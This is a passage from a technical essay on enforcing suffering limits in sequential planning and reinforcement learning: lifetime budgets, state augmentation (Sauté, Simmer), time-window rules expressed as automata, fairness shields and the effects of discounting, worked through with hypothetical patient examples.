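The planner's work depends on how many different totals it has to track. If it records suffering in whole numbers, a budget of 10 allows only eleven totals, from 0 to 10, however long the life is. With more precise records, the number of totals can grow exponentially with the number of periods. If the possible amounts of suffering in successive periods are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the planner can accept or avoid each one, every combination gives a different total, so 15 periods give 32,768 totals. In the experiments by McMahan and Zhu, the exact method took about a minute on randomly generated problems with only 15 periods.

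They prove that the problem is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In a medical version, the planner accepts or declines one treatment each period, knowing its benefit and how much suffering it causes. Choosing the most beneficial set of treatments within the suffering budget is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

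Keeping two budgets is much harder than keeping one. Suppose five burdens of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3 units arrive in that order. Each must fall on one of two people, and each person has a budget of 11. Both budgets can be kept if one person takes the 7 and the 4 and the other takes the 5 and both 3s, but the planner has to find this solution before assigning the third burden. The natural rule of giving each burden to whoever has suffered less so far fails here. The first person takes the 7, the second takes the 5 and the 4, and the first takes a 3. They have then suffered 10 and 9 units, so the last burden puts whoever takes it over budget.

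With many burdens, this is the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, which is also NP-complete. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding any policy that keeps two budgets is NP-hard, even if the planner doesn't care how much good the policy does. So no fast method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best possible value, because any policy it found would have to keep both budgets.

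They get round this by letting the planner exceed the budget slightly. The planner rounds each period's suffering down to a multiple of some small step before adding it to the total, which leaves fewer totals to consider. Over ten periods with a step of 0.1, the recorded total is at most 1 unit too low. A planner with a budget of 10 might therefore let someone suffer up to 11, but it achieves at least as much value as the best policy that keeps strictly to 10. When the planner could exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent, problems with 100 periods took about two seconds to solve.

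The designer can restore the strict limit by planning with a budget of 9, so that the total stays within 10 even with the possible error of 1. The planner may then miss good options that cause between 9 and 10 units of suffering. In tests on small random problems, this method matched the exact optimum in nearly every trial. But the loss can be much greater when a slightly smaller budget rules out one large indivisible option, as with the early operation.

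These hardness results describe the worst cases. Planning with one person's budget, recorded on a coarse scale, is tractable. The difficulty comes from fine measurements and from tracking several budgets at once.

### Learning to stay within a budget

The methods above need a model that gives the probability of each outcome, but many systems learn by trial and error instead. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adapts state augmentation to these systems by changing the agent's environment and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged. The agent observes the remaining budget along with the ordinary state. It incurs the ordinary cost of its task until the budget is overspent, and then a penalty n in every period.

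With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. Learning algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so the designer chooses a large finite penalty, n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those under an infinite penalty as n grows. For any particular n, though, the best policy may still exceed the budget if the expected gain in reward outweighs the expected penalty.

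They tested the method on several simulated tasks. In one, a small robot had to reach a goal past an unsafe region, with a budget of 20. The next table shows results from training. Higher task scores are better. The last two columns give the costs that 90 and 99 per cent of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90% of runs at most | 99% of runs at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
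| No constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Cap on average cost (CPO) | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Cap on average cost (Lagrangian) | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Cap on the worst 1% of runs | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained agent's average cost was already below 20, so the caps on average cost did not constrain it, even though at least a tenth of its runs had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté almost eliminated these high-cost runs, with only a slightly lower task score. Its average cost was 0.19 and 99 per cent of its runs had zero cost, so the remaining runs averaged about 19 or more, and Sootla and colleagues report that a few exceeded the budget. In a robot-arm task with a budget of 10, 99 per cent of Sauté's runs had a cost of at most 9.1, and its task score was within 1 per cent of the unconstrained agent's.

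They also removed the remaining budget from what the agent could observe. In a double-pendulum balancing task, the agent became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. This is the same loss as in the two-period example, where a planner without memory has to treat every patient as if the budget were already spent. The removal did little harm in a simpler pendulum task, where every run started in almost the same position, so the agent's current state gave a good indication of how much it had already spent.

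Because the budget is the starting value of one observation, a single policy can serve people with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, then tested them on budgets of 40 and 80. These agents kept to the new limits more reliably than agents trained only on a budget of 60. A health service could use such a policy for patients who arrive with very different amounts of past suffering.

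Sauté does not prevent the agent from exceeding its budget while it is still learning. Its successor, Simmer, starts training with a tight budget and gradually raises it to the real one. Sootla and colleagues designed it this way because they observed that agents with smaller budgets usually cause smaller bursts of cost early in training. One version follows a schedule but adjusts the budget when recent costs are too high or comfortably low, and another learns when to raise it.

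On six robot navigation tasks that capped average cost, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 during training. Cost per step over the whole of training was 22 to 30 per cent lower than with the same algorithm at a fixed budget. In the simplest task, it was 1.77 units per hundred steps instead of 2.51, and the final reward was 25.2 instead of 26.2. In a separate pendulum task with an almost-sure budget, Simmer reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget. There was still a burst of these runs at the start of training, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. A planner for patients would therefore have to do this stage of its learning in simulation, or some of the first patients would exceed their budgets.

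### A bounded price for overspending

An infinite penalty also makes it hard to prove how quickly an agent learns, because the proofs usually need rewards within fixed bounds. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (September 2026), Yu, Bae and Lee keep the added state but replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one. Their agent acts in one endless run and must meet a requirement on average over time.

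The added number z rises when the agent falls short of the requirement in a step and falls when the agent does better than required. A function Φ gives the total penalty for each level of z:

Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0,

Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W,

Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W.

At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus Φ(z_t) − Φ(z_{t+1}). This added term lowers the reward when z rises above zero and restores the loss when z falls again, so the total penalty over the whole run is just Φ at the final level. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, the first unit of overspending adds 0.1 to the penalty, the tenth adds 1.9, and every unit after that adds 2. An agent that can gain 3 by overspending one more unit therefore has a reason to do it.

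Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total violation after T steps grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The reward lost compared with the best permitted policy has the same kind of bound. A violation of exactly √T would be 100 units after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average per step would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 while the total kept growing. In a simulated test of 32,000 steps, total violation and lost reward both grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the violations of two of the older methods grew in proportion to it.

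Part of the reason for this success is that the agent only has to learn how its environment behaves, not how the added number changes, which is simple arithmetic. This is true of every method in this section.

The guarantee suits a service that must meet a standard on average over many years. It is too weak for one person's suffering because it allows the total to grow without limit. It also lets the agent use a surplus from good times to offset later violations. For example, if z has fallen to −20, the next 20 units of violation carry no penalty.

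### Letting good periods refill the budget

The suffering budget has so far only ever shrunk. A designer could let good periods refill it by giving them negative costs. McMahan and Zhu use negative costs for petrol stations, where a car regains some of the fuel it has used. If every unit of happiness restores one unit, the cost of a period is −w_t, and the running total after period t is

−(w_0 + w_1 + … + w_t).

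If this total must be at most B when life ends, the budget is a lifetime floor at L = −B. But with refills, the total can rise above B and come down again, so a limit at the end of life is no longer equivalent to a limit at every moment. The rule c_t ≤ η_t still enforces the limit at every moment, which is stricter than the lifetime floor.

The following table uses a budget of 5. In its last row, good periods can restore the budget to 5 but can't raise it higher. Steady passes every test.

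| Rule (B = 5) | Early operation | Chronic | Late agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refills | fails | fails | fails |
| Refills, limit at the end of life | passes | fails | passes |
| Refills, limit at every moment | fails | fails | passes |
| Refills up to a full budget, limit at every moment | fails | fails | fails |

The rules give different results because they differ on when happiness can compensate for suffering. Without refills, it never can. Under the end-of-life limit, it can whether it comes before or after the suffering. The anytime limit counts only happiness the person has already had, so it permits agony after nine good periods but forbids an operation followed by nine good periods.

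The anytime limit guarantees that a person who dies unexpectedly will have had an acceptable life so far, and it doesn't rely on predictions. Morally, though, it seems to get the order of compensation wrong, because it uses earlier happiness to offset later suffering. A student who accepts a miserable year for a better career is compensated by what comes later, and few people think that a happy childhood makes it acceptable to put someone in agony at 60. The most convincing compensation is a later benefit that the suffering makes possible. A running total can't identify such a benefit, because it doesn't record what caused the good periods.

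Capping the refills stops a planner from saving up happiness to offset later agony, but agony can still recur. With a budget capped at 10, a period at −8 leaves 2 units, and two periods at +6 restore the full 10. The planner could keep repeating this cycle, putting the person at −8 for a third of their life.

Refills also make planning harder. Under an end-of-life limit, the planner can't discard a path as soon as it overspends, because later happiness may bring the total back within the limit. McMahan and Zhu handle this by setting limits so loose that they never matter before the last period, so the planner must track many more totals. Sauté's penalty would start too early, since it applies from the first moment of overspending. With refills, a path can also include a single cost far larger than B and still meet the limit, so even the method that allows slight overspending can become NP-hard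 unless the designer caps each cost.

### A separate ledger for each person

A suffering floor is supposed to protect each person, so each person needs a separate ledger. If the planner records 10 possible levels of remaining budget for each of 20 people, there are

10^20

combinations. A table with one byte for each would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives, before the planner had recorded anything about the people's health. The bound that McMahan and Zhu prove on the number of totals likewise grows exponentially with the number of budgets. Sauté adds one number to the agent's observations for each budget. A neural network can take in 20 numbers without listing every combination, but Sootla and colleagues did not treat the case of several constraints, and they warn that the larger state may make learning slower.

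Tracking one shared budget would be far simpler, but it would defeat the purpose of the floor. If 20 people have a joint budget of 200 units, the planner can let one of them suffer all 200.

Better shortcuts depend on the structure of the problem. If what happens to one patient never affects another, the planner can solve 20 separate problems with 10 levels each, or 200 entries in all. Sharing nurses, beds or money links the problems. If the patients are interchangeable, the planner only needs to know how many are at each level, which reduces 10^20 combinations to about 10 million. Real patients differ in their illnesses, so this second shortcut would work only within groups of similar people.

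Ledgers also create a problem that a momentary floor avoids. A service that first meets someone at 50 has to decide whether to give them a full budget or subtract their earlier suffering. Subtracting it fits the idea of a lifetime claim, but the service would have to ask patients about their past lives, which Davies feared would humiliate them, and rely on memories that may be badly wrong.

Small errors also accumulate in a lifetime budget. If a system records each day's suffering as 0.1 units too low, each check against a momentary floor is off by only 0.1 units, but the running total is off by 2,920 units after 80 years.

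### After the budget runs out

When the remaining budget reaches zero, the rule c_t ≤ η_t permits no further suffering. The person must stay at or above zero in every remaining period of their life, a much stricter requirement than a momentary floor at −4. The rule forbids even an injection that puts them at −1 for one period.

A lifetime budget has odd results when people's interests conflict. Suppose one person has used up a budget of 10 and another hasn't suffered at all. The planner must either give the first a headache at −1 or put the second at −8. The budget requires it to put the second at −8. The first person does have a stronger lifetime claim, but it is hard to believe that suffering from years ago makes their headache worse than someone else's agony.

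Often the planner can't avoid further suffering. Someone whose illness has used up their budget is probably still ill, so every option may exceed it. The planner then needs a fallback, and some of the obvious ones are bad. Sauté's penalty is the same in every period after a person exceeds the budget, however much they go on to suffer, so the agent has no incentive to relieve them. A cap on the probability of overspending ignores the size of a breach, so it also fails to discourage further harm to the people who have already suffered most.

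The planner should instead keep counting, as it does when it adds up shortfalls below a momentary floor. Here the measure is the excess over the budget,

max(0, c_0 + … + c_T − B).

If the planner minimises this excess before considering anything else, it will always try to relieve someone who is over budget, but it will also sacrifice any amount of other people's happiness to spare that person a headache. If it instead applies a fixed penalty to each unit of excess, as the method of Yu and colleagues does once the excess is large, it still has a reason to help but doesn't give every mild discomfort absolute priority. This turns the limit into a weight, but for someone already over budget, a high weight seems better than a strict limit because the suffering at stake may be very mild.

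## Limits on how suffering is grouped in time

Two patients each have three periods at −3 and seven at +2. The first patient's bad periods come in a row, while the second has three good periods between each bad one and the next. Both suffer 9 units in total, so a budget of 10 permits both lives. A momentary floor at −4 also permits both, because neither patient falls below −3. A designer who thinks an unbroken spell is worse than the same suffering spread out needs a limit that depends on the order of the periods.

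Engineers use such limits for computers that control machinery, because these computers can often miss an occasional deadline but not several close together. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) defines four limits on how many deadlines a system may miss within a window of consecutive tasks. The software package WeaklyHard.jl analyses limits of this kind, including caps on misses in any window, caps on misses in a row, and a requirement that every window contain a run of successes.

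The same kinds of rule can apply to suffering. A period is bad if it is below −2, so every period in the chronic path is bad, even though the path never breaches the floor at −4. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the paths, and the steady path passes all three.

| Rule | Early operation | Chronic | Late agony | Largest share of bad periods in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
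| Never three bad periods in a row | passes | fails | passes | 2/3 |
| At most two bad periods in any seven | passes | fails | passes | 2/7 |
| Two good periods after every bad one | passes | fails | unclear | 1/3 |

It is unclear whether the recovery rule permits late agony, because the person dies before any recovery. If death doesn't excuse the missing good periods, the rule permits early operation and forbids late agony. But a planner that must be certain of following the rule could then never permit a bad period for anyone who might die soon afterwards.

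None of these rules limits how bad a bad period can be, so they need a momentary floor as well. A guaranteed respite lets a patient decide, while she isn't in severe pain, whether to continue a painful treatment.

### Never three bad periods in a row

A planner can't enforce this rule if it tracks only each patient's total suffering. Suppose one patient's last three periods were bad, bad, good and another's were good, bad, bad, with every bad period at −3. Both have suffered 6 units, but the rule permits another bad period only for the first patient.

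The planner needs to track how many bad periods have passed since the last good one. It can do this with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state.

| Bad periods in a row so far | Next state after a good period | Next state after a bad period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | breach |

Write u for the machine's state, x for the label "good" or "bad", and δ for the table, so that u′ = δ(u, x). As with a running total, the planner treats each pair (s, u) as a single state. The new transition probabilities are

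P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, x), and 0 otherwise,

where x is the label of the period in which the patient moves from s to s′. With u in the state, the problem is Markovian again.

In one example, a patient with an illness is either stable or having a flare-up. When she is stable, the planner can let her rest or treat her. Rest gives her a good period and keeps her stable. Treatment brings a lasting benefit, but it makes the period bad and causes a flare-up one time in four. A flare-up lasts one bad period whatever the planner does, and then she is stable again. If she starts stable with no recent bad periods, five pairs can arise.

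| Condition | Bad periods in a row so far | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | rest or treat |
| Stable | 1 | rest |
| Stable | 2 | rest |
| Flare-up | 1 | wait, which leads to stable with a count of 2 |
| Flare-up | 2 | nothing prevents a breach |

The backward algorithm that finds points of no return for a momentary floor works here too. It first removes the flare-up state with a count of 2, because a third bad period is then certain. Next it rules out treating a stable patient whose count is 1. That treatment would be only her second bad period in a row, but it might cause a flare-up, which would be the third.

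The planner can therefore treat her whenever the previous period was good. After three in four treatments, she needs one period of rest before the next. Otherwise she has a flare-up and then a rest, so on average she gets one treatment every 2.25 periods. If the planner used a policy based only on her condition, it could never treat her, because any chance of treatment while she is stable creates some chance of three treatments in a row.

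### At most two bad periods in any seven

For this rule, the planner has to remember which of the last six periods were bad, since the next period completes a window of seven. Six periods can form 64 patterns of good and bad, but only those with at most two bad periods are permitted. There is one pattern with none, six with one and 15 with two:

1 + 6 + 15 = 22.

If the memory already contains two bad periods, the next must be good. After each period, the planner drops the oldest entry and adds the newest.

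The smallest possible machine has 21 states, because two of the 22 memories are interchangeable. The planner can treat a memory whose only bad period was six periods ago as a clean one, because that bad period isn't enough to forbid another now and drops out of the memory after the next period.

For a limit of two bad periods in any window of W periods, the smallest machine has W(W − 1)/2 states, so long windows need many states. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) gives about 45,000 states for a limit of two missed deadlines in any 300. It replaces this machine with a smaller one that accepts every permitted sequence and some forbidden ones. The smaller machine can still be used to prove that a system is safe, because a proof that covers every accepted sequence also covers the permitted ones. But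 a planner that used it to enforce a floor could allow breaches. The planner would need a machine that rejects every forbidden sequence, even if it also rejects some permitted ones.

Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study agents that must satisfy a limit in every window of w consecutive steps while learning which actions bring the most reward. They use the last w − 1 actions as the state. A one-step window limits each step, and a window as long as the whole run can express a limit on the total, so window limits range from momentary floors to lifetime floors.

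They also prove that an agent can get stuck with one steady course of action because every way of switching to another breaks the limit, even though either would be permitted on its own. For example, a patient might need one of two drugs every day, and each drug might be safe alone but dangerous within a week of the other. The planner then has to keep using whichever drug it tries first, even if the other is better. Where switching is possible, the method of Hosseini and colleagues kept every window within its limit in tests on recommending items and choosing between language models. Those limits apply to the agent's own actions, which it controls completely, whereas a patient's bad periods also depend on chance.

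### Calendar windows and sliding windows

Institutions often count bad days by calendar period instead. A hospital might allow each patient at most two a month. A patient could then have four bad days in a row, two at the end of one month and two at the start of the next, without exceeding the limit.

The calendar rule is easier to track. With 30-day months, the planner needs the date and a count of 0, 1 or 2, which gives at most 90 states. A limit of two in any 30 consecutive days needs at least 435. A modern computer can handle either, so having fewer states hardly justifies the weaker protection, at least for one patient.

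If records are available only by month, the designer can allow one bad day a month. Any 30 consecutive days span at most two such months, so they contain at most two bad days. However, this rule also forbids two bad days in the same month, even if they are weeks apart.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

Designers can write rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The rule against three bad periods in a row becomes

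G ¬(bad ∧ X bad ∧ X X bad).

G means "in every period", X means "in the next period", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Software can convert formulas that use these symbols into automata. *DeepDFA* (2026) illustrates the approach with a navigation task inspired by the game Minecraft.

The recovery rule is

G (bad → (X good ∧ X X good)),

where the arrow means "if … then". Logicians distinguish a strong X, which requires a next period to exist, from a weak X, which is satisfied if the sequence has ended. Late agony fails the recovery rule with the strong version and passes with the weak one, so the designer has to settle the question about death before the software can build the automaton.

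A reward machine is an automaton that also gives the agent a reward for each transition. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for which events cause which transitions, and a reward for each transition. For the rule against three bad periods, the designer could attach a penalty of 1,000 to the transition from state 2 to breach. But a finite penalty has the same weakness as in Sauté, so blocking the action gives stronger protection.

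Reward machines can also have a rejecting state, which ends the run. But a person's life continues after a breach, so the automaton should keep counting a fourth and fifth bad period, just as a budget should keep counting after it is overspent.

The automaton also depends on the labels it receives. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that ordinary reward machines need a suitable labelling function, which here decides whether a period is good or bad. Labelling mistakes matter more for some rules than for others. If the system labels the third of five consecutive bad periods as good, the count returns to 0 and the automaton never detects a run of three. Under a limit of two bad periods in any seven, the same mistake lets at most one extra bad period into a window.

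### When to check

Even with the right memory, a planner can check a rule too rarely. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. The table shows how many each country has received by the end of each month.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | A 20,000, B 0 | A 40,000, B 0 | A 40,000, B 20,000 | A 40,000, B 40,000 |
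| Equal shipments | 10,000 each | 20,000 each | 30,000 each | 40,000 each |

The totals are equal at the end, but under the first plan the people of B spend two months without any vaccine. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four times at which to assess a history:

- Long-term assessment looks only at the end.
- Periodic assessment takes place at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime assessment takes place after every step.
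- Bounded assessment takes place whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after each million vaccines.

The scheme uses one function to measure how each person is doing after any history, another to combine these measurements into a score, and a filter to select the times that count.

They study fairness between people, so most of their scores compare one person's share with another's and, like other measures of equality, could be perfect when everyone suffers equally. They also judge a policy by its average score over possible histories, which could hide one person's terrible life, just as an expected budget could. Their treatment of timing and memory still applies to floors.

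*Momentary and Lifetime Suffering Floors in Sequential Decision-Making* proves that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measurement has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. Limits on runs, windows and recovery meet this condition however long a life is, as does a suffering budget in whole numbers. A rule that bad periods must never outnumber good ones does not meet it, because someone could build up any surplus of good periods and the planner would have to remember its size. For a life of known length, a finite memory is still enough, because the surplus can't exceed the number of periods.

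Adding memory creates more states to learn about. FairQCM, the learning algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues propose, makes this easier by reusing experience. After each real step, it calculates what would have followed if the agent had started with a different memory but taken the same action with the same outcome. In the flare-up example, treating a patient with a count of 0 would also provide data for counts of 1 and 2, without putting anyone through more bad periods. This works only if the patient's recorded condition includes every way past suffering affects her response. If two bad periods have weakened her but her condition is still recorded as "stable", the reused data will be wrong.

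They tested FairQCM in two simulations, each with ten training runs of 1,000 episodes. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter 80 per cent of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The score at each step is the sum of log(doughnuts received + 1) over the customers, which favours even shares. FairQCM added up to 32 imagined experiences per step and had a higher total score than the other learning methods with memory.

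In the second simulation, a bank makes loans over 40 steps to two groups of two people. The groups start with repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The bank must keep the number of loans to each group as equal as possible while earning a profit margin of at least 10 per cent. FairQCM, with at most ten imagined experiences per step, again had the best fairness score, and every method met the profit target. These are small problems with simple memories, so they are better evidence for the idea of reusing experience than for how it would work in a hospital.

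### Shields that use the history

A shield can enforce a rule about past events if it stores the right information about them. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) builds shields that check a classifier's decisions to accept or reject people and change some of them to keep two groups' acceptance rates close together. The shield works backwards from the last decision. It assigns a penalty of zero to a final record that meets the limit and an infinite penalty to one that doesn't, then chooses the lowest-penalty changes that avoid an infinite penalty. It only has to count how many people from each group have appeared and how many it has accepted, so the computation grows polynomially with the number of decisions instead of exponentially.

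Without shields, the classifiers broke the limit on the gap in acceptance rates over 100 decisions in 44 per cent of cases, and the limit on the gap in acceptance rates for qualified people over 75 decisions in 65 per cent. With shields, they never broke either limit. When the permitted gap was 10 percentage points, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9 per cent under the first limit, but by up to about 60 per cent under the second.

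Resetting the count causes problems here, as it does with calendar months. In one of their examples, adapted to periods of 100 decisions, a shield first handles one person from group A and 99 from group B and rejects them all. It then handles 99 from A and one from B and accepts them all. The groups have equal acceptance rates within each period, but overall the rate is 99 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B. In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, a shield that reset each period kept acceptance rates within the limit in about 96 per cent of runs, while one that took earlier periods into account did so in every run.

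Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) object in *Energy Shields for Fairness* that such shields switch abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. Their newer shield changes decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from its target. It keeps the average within a tolerated range with high probability and guides it towards the target in the long run. This suits averages, where one more bad decision makes little difference. But under a rule against three bad periods in a row, a shield that intervened only 90 per cent of the time would let some third bad periods through. A planner could still intervene only some of the time after the first bad period, as long as it always blocked the third.

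A fairness constraint is also easier for a shield to enforce than a limit on suffering, because the shield makes the final decision itself. For example, a fairness shield can always accept the next applicant, whereas a suffering shield can't always give a sick person a good day.

### Learning a rule from labelled lives

Sometimes people can recognise an unacceptable history without being able to write down the rule it breaks. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a neural network on sequences labelled safe or unsafe. The network processes each sequence one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, h, that summarises what has happened so far. It estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole sequence, so one very unsafe step is enough to give the sequence a low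 score. The agent then chooses its actions using its current state and h.

They tested this on nine simulated control tasks. In some of them, an agent could spend at most three of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. In another, a server room could not be too hot for two steps in a row. The network learned these rules from about 400,000 sequences per task and classified 97 to 99 per cent of sequences correctly. The agents learned to earn good rewards while meeting the target of obeying the true rule from start to finish in at least 90 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't observe h still did fairly well on most tasks, but did worse on two walking and hopping tasks and on one where a car drives in circles.

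A target of 90 per cent is far too low for severe suffering, and raising it wouldn't remove the network's own errors. The labels came from a program that already contained the rule, whereas people judging real lives would disagree and make mistakes. Nobody could ethically produce hundreds of thousands of bad lives as training data. Anyone can check a count of 0, 1 or 2, but a patient or regulator can't easily check a list of numbers inside a neural network. It would be safer to use labelled histories to help designers find a rule, which they could then write as an automaton and enforce with a shield.

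## How discounting and time horizons change what a floor protects

Early operation and late agony contain the same total suffering because every period has so far counted equally. Most planning algorithms use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the value of whatever happens t periods ahead by γ^t. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes discounted reward as the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error. A designer who adds a suffering budget to such a system may therefore discount suffering without deciding to.

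### The four paths at γ = 0.8

| Path | Suffering, undiscounted | Suffering, discounted | Discounted budget of 2 | Total welfare, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | passes | 8.9 |
| Early operation | 8 | 8 | fails | 12.8 |
| Chronic | 30 | 13.4 | fails | −13.4 |
| Late agony | 8 | 1.07 | passes | 24.9 |

The operation happens in the first period, so it still counts as 8. The late agony comes nine periods later, so it counts as only 8 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.07. A discounted budget of 2 therefore rules out the operation, which may make nine good periods possible, but allows the late agony, which brings no later benefit. It would allow the late agony even at −14.

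At γ = 0.8, a lifetime floor at 0 permits the same options as before, but late agony now has almost twice the total of early operation. If γ falls below about 0.57, early operation fails the lifetime floor too, because the later good periods count for too little to offset the first period.

Discounting doesn't affect a momentary floor that applies separately in every period. The condition w_t ≥ −4 has no sum over time to discount, and the per-step caps in the survey by Wachi and colleagues have no discount factor. A designer could still introduce one by mistake, for example by writing the condition as γ^t c_t ≤ 4, which at γ = 0.8 would allow someone to fall to −29 in the tenth period.

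The protection also weakens if the designer replaces the floor with a cap on the discounted number of breaches. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and γ = 0.8. A breach in the first period counts as 1, so the cap forbids it. But a planner could leave someone below the floor from the twelfth period onwards, because those breaches together count as only 0.43.

Penalties shrink in the same way. A penalty of 100 for a breach nine periods away is worth 13.4 today, so a planner would accept the breach for an immediate gain of 14. Sauté, Sootla and colleagues' method for keeping a learning agent within its budget, discounts its finite penalty along with the other task costs, so that penalty shrinks too, although an infinite one would remain infinite.

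### A budget that earns interest

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 5 periods at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Later periods still count, but together they count no more than that many periods at full weight.

With discounting, the rule for the remaining budget becomes

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ.

Dividing the remaining budget by γ converts it to the next period's units, so the planner can use the same rule at every date. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, so at γ = 0.8 an unused budget grows by 25 per cent per period.

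Even a small monthly discount rate can have a large effect over a lifetime. At γ = 0.99 a month, one unit of unused budget permits about 124 units of suffering forty years later, compared with about 1.6 units at γ = 0.999. Both factors look close to 1, so a designer should work out their effect over decades before choosing between them.

With discounting, a person can suffer forever without exceeding a lifetime suffering budget, as long as the suffering in each period is at most (1 − γ) times the budget. With a budget of 15 and γ = 0.8, a planner can keep someone at −3 forever, since 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Without discounting, the same budget would run out after five periods.

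### Discounting as a chance of death

Discounting can also represent the chance that a process will stop. Suppose a life ends after each period with probability 1 − γ, whatever the planner does. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the expected total up to the end of this life equals the discounted total of a life that never ends. At γ = 0.8, a person has a 13.4 per cent chance of living to the last period of late agony. The expected suffering is therefore 1.07, although anyone who lives that long suffers the full 8.

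This reading justifies discounting better than the idea that later pain matters less, but it turns the budget into a limit on expected suffering, which gives no guarantee to the people who survive. The discount factor must also match the real risk of death. A γ of 0.99 a month implies a risk of about 11 per cent a year, which might be realistic for patients with a serious illness but not for healthy 30-year-olds.

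Dewanto and Gallagher add that a fixed γ may be inaccurate when the risk of stopping depends on a person's condition or the planner's actions. In medicine, that risk nearly always does. A planner can instead include death as a state in its model, with a probability that depends on the patient and the treatment. It should then leave suffering undiscounted, or it will count the risk of death twice.

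A discounted limit can still guarantee a momentary floor up to a chosen date. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, study agents that have to stay within a safe set of states. If p_t is the probability of being below the floor in period t, their condition amounts to

p_0 + γp_1 + γ²p_2 + … ≤ γ^T δ.

Each period up to T has a weight of at least γ^T, so the undiscounted breach probabilities up to T add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of any breach by T is also at most δ.

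With γ = 0.99 a month, T = 480 and δ = 0.01, the discounted sum must be at most 0.00008. The planner then has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a breach for 480 months. The guarantee does not cover later months, and a policy certain to put someone below the floor permanently from month 1,397 could still meet the condition. That is 116 years away, so a designer protecting one person can choose a T longer than any plausible life. A longer T makes the condition much tighter, however, and it may be impossible to meet.

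Paternain and colleagues prove that the discounted constraint can be met if some policy's risk of ever causing a breach is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ, which is about one in 1.2 million in this example. For an undiscounted problem that ends after month 480, the corresponding figure is δ/(T + 1), or about one in 48,000. The undiscounted version is therefore easier to guarantee when the length of the problem is known.

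### Averages over an endless future

Designers of systems that run indefinitely sometimes limit the long-run average instead. This is the value that

(c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1})/N

approaches as N grows. It treats all dates alike, but any finite stretch of suffering disappears from it. If someone spends 1,000 periods at −8 and never suffers again, the total stays at 8,000 while N grows without limit, so the average tends to zero. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the same effect for rewards early in an agent's life.

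Policies whose rewards differ only at the start have the same long-run average reward. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an example in which every fixed policy has an average reward of −1, although one has better early rewards than the others. In this example, discounting identifies the better policy only if the discount factor γ is above 10/11.

If a hospital runs forever, each patient's life takes up only a finite part of the time over which suffering is averaged. A limit on average suffering therefore doesn't protect any individual patient, because the hospital could meet any such limit while everyone now alive was in agony, as long as later patients fared well.

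Discounting has the opposite fault. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) argue in *ACPO* that limits on discounted costs encourage algorithms to find policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Yu and colleagues cite them for the point that a bound on discounted cost need not bound the long-run average. The next table shows how much the two measures can differ in an endless life with γ = 0.8.

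| Endless life | Discounted suffering | Long-run average suffering |
|---|---|---|
| −8 for ten periods, then no suffering | 35.7 | 0 |
| No suffering for 14 periods, then −8 forever | 1.8 | 8 |
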